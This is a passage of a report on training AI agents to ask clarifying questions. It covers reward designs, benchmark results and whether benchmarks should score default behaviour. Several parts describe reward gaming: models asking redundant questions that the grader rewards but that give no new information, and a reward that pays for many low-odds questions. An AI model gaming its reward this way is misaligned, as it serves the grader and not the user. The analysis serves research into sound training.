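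Developers can change a model's default behavior through training, but adding a simulated user may not be enough. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a version of Qwen2.5-7B never asked questions at the start of reinforcement learning. After training with a simulated user who could reply, but with reward only for the final answer, it asked for clarification on only 8.7% of ambiguous questions.

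They then added two rewards. The first pays for a useful reply from the user. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is proportional to

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague question that brings no new information scores roughly zero.

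The second reward is for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly.

| Added reward | Asks about ambiguous questions (%) | Asks about clear questions (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |
| Useful reply | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
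| Right time to ask | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |

The second reward had the largest effect on how often the model asked, and the two together gave the best answers. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. For every 100 questions, the model with both rewards would request clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so most of its requests would be unnecessary.

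The model asked much less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases. This is good evidence that it didn't learn to ask about everything, but weaker evidence that it would ask before cancelling a flight, because all these tests involved answering questions rather than taking actions.

### HiL-Bench's training experiment

Trinh and colleagues trained a model on agent tasks. They used Qwen3 32B and ran separate experiments for database queries and software engineering, with 120 training tasks in each. The reward had three parts:

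- 0.3 points for each question about a blocker (a gap that the agent can't resolve alone)
- −0.1 points for each irrelevant or repeated question
- at the end, the share of the task's blockers that the model had asked about, from 0 to 1

The model received no reward for completing the task. They used these parts because Ask-F1, their combined measure of precision and recall, gives the model too little feedback during a run.

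On 30 new tasks in each field, the trained models asked more relevant questions, found more of the blockers and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved the model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing what it can't resolve.

The results show only that the habit carried over to a new subject. Both fields used the same tool for asking and the same reply to irrelevant questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would survive in a different harness. The gains appear in a chart without exact figures, and with 30 tasks, each extra success raises the score by 3.3 points, so a small gain could be chance.

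The reward also encourages questions that are unlikely to succeed. In a task with four blockers, asking about a new one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss subtracts 0.1, so another question raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success is above about 15%. A model that found all four blockers but also asked 20 useless questions would score 1.2 + 1 − 2 = 0.2, more than the zero it would get for asking nothing.

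The trained models didn't become this wasteful, since their precision rose. But every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so the results don't show whether the models also started asking questions on tasks without blockers. A developer who uses this reward should add such tasks and deduct points for any question.

### "Asking What Matters": a separate model that asks

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) left the coding agent unchanged and trained a second model, CLARITI, to ask questions before the agent starts. They built CLARITI on Qwen3 8B and trained it first on 3,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 software issues with missing information.

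Its reward is the average of four scores:

1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the issue.
2. **Diversity:** the share of questions that aren't generic or near copies of others.
3. **Answerability:** the share of questions that the full version of the issue answers. This stands in for what a user would know.
4. **Relevance:** how much the kind of information requested tends to help the coding agent.

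Vijayvargiya and colleagues set the weights for relevance by removing different kinds of information from issues and measuring the effect on the agent's success. Error messages seemed to matter most, though the differences between categories were uncertain. A set of questions that fails an early stage gets no reward from later stages. Otherwise, the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts it already had.

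They tested the questions on 250 incomplete issues from projects that weren't in the training data. A simulated user supplied the answers, and the same coding agent then tried to fix each issue.

| Who asks | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0 | 2.2 |
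| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the issue is complete | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI, a small model, recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. It solved only three more issues than GPT-5, so the two are about equal, but CLARITI did this with 41% fewer questions.

Asking isn't enough by itself. Without the answerability reward, CLARITI asked 2.5 questions per issue and helped very little. Gulati and colleagues found a similar pattern in their office sessions, where GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Those are different models, so the questions may not explain the gap, but a developer would be unwise to reward a higher ask rate alone.

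CLARITI's behavior carried over to new software projects, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test it on other kinds of work. It also asks all its questions at the start, so it can't help when the agent looks up "my booking" halfway through a run and finds two bookings. The coding agent's own default behavior doesn't change, so a deployer who removed CLARITI would have the same agent as before.

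### Questions that earn reward but don't help

Training can reinforce questions that look useful to the grader but give the agent no new information. Without the non-redundancy reward, CLARITI asked for facts that the issue already stated. For example, if the issue said that a build failed with exit code 1, CLARITI might ask for the exit code. The model trained by Li and colleagues sometimes asked a question and then answered it itself without waiting for the user.

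Unrealistic simulated users are a problem in training too. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the copy trained with an ordinary role-playing model over the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained copy 58% of the time.

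That is encouraging, but the study covered general conversation rather than agent tasks. In τ-bench conversations, Zhou and colleagues found that specialized simulators, including one trained on real users' messages, resembled people less than most general models did. They attribute this to the specialized models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. A developer training an airline agent may therefore need recordings of real airline customers, and should test the trained agent with people before relying on its new behavior.

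### Should a benchmark score defaults at all?

One objection to this re-scoring is that a benchmark should measure ability and leave default behavior to instructions. How often an agent should ask depends on where it works. Someone who leaves a job running overnight wants few questions, while an airline wants its agent to check before every cancellation. A score that mixes skill with restraint can hide a weakness in either. If one note in a prompt can cut the number of questions by a third, as in *LHAW*'s experiment, the deployer seems better placed than the benchmark's designers to decide how often the agent should ask.

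But many users never write such a note, so they get whatever default behavior the training produced. With an open-weight model, they may also be using a harness the developer never tested. Even a careful deployer can't foresee every gap.

The first side is right about how to measure skill. Fully specified tasks are the fairest test of whether an agent can repair a program, and OpenAI had good reason to remove unclear issues from SWE-bench. The first side is also right that no single rate of asking questions suits everyone.

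But a benchmark meant to measure only ability can measure other things too. In the re-scoring example, the two agents were equally good at tasks with complete instructions, yet the old rule gave the asker 63 points on those tasks and the guesser 72. The asker scored lower only because nobody answered its questions. Developers who choose between models by that score are also choosing whether the model asks or guesses by default. In a pure test of skill, an agent that asks should at least be told that the instructions are complete and be allowed to continue without losing points.

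The second side is right about what a buyer needs to know, especially when an agent can delete files or spend money. That calls for a separate test of defaults, with neutral instructions and a user who can answer. A report could publish how often the model asks in that test, and how often it asks on the same tasks when told to ask about missing details. If the added instruction makes the model ask much more often on incomplete tasks but not on complete ones, a deployer can fix most of the problem with a sentence in the prompt. If the model rarely asks even with the instruction, the deployer will need approval rules or a different model.
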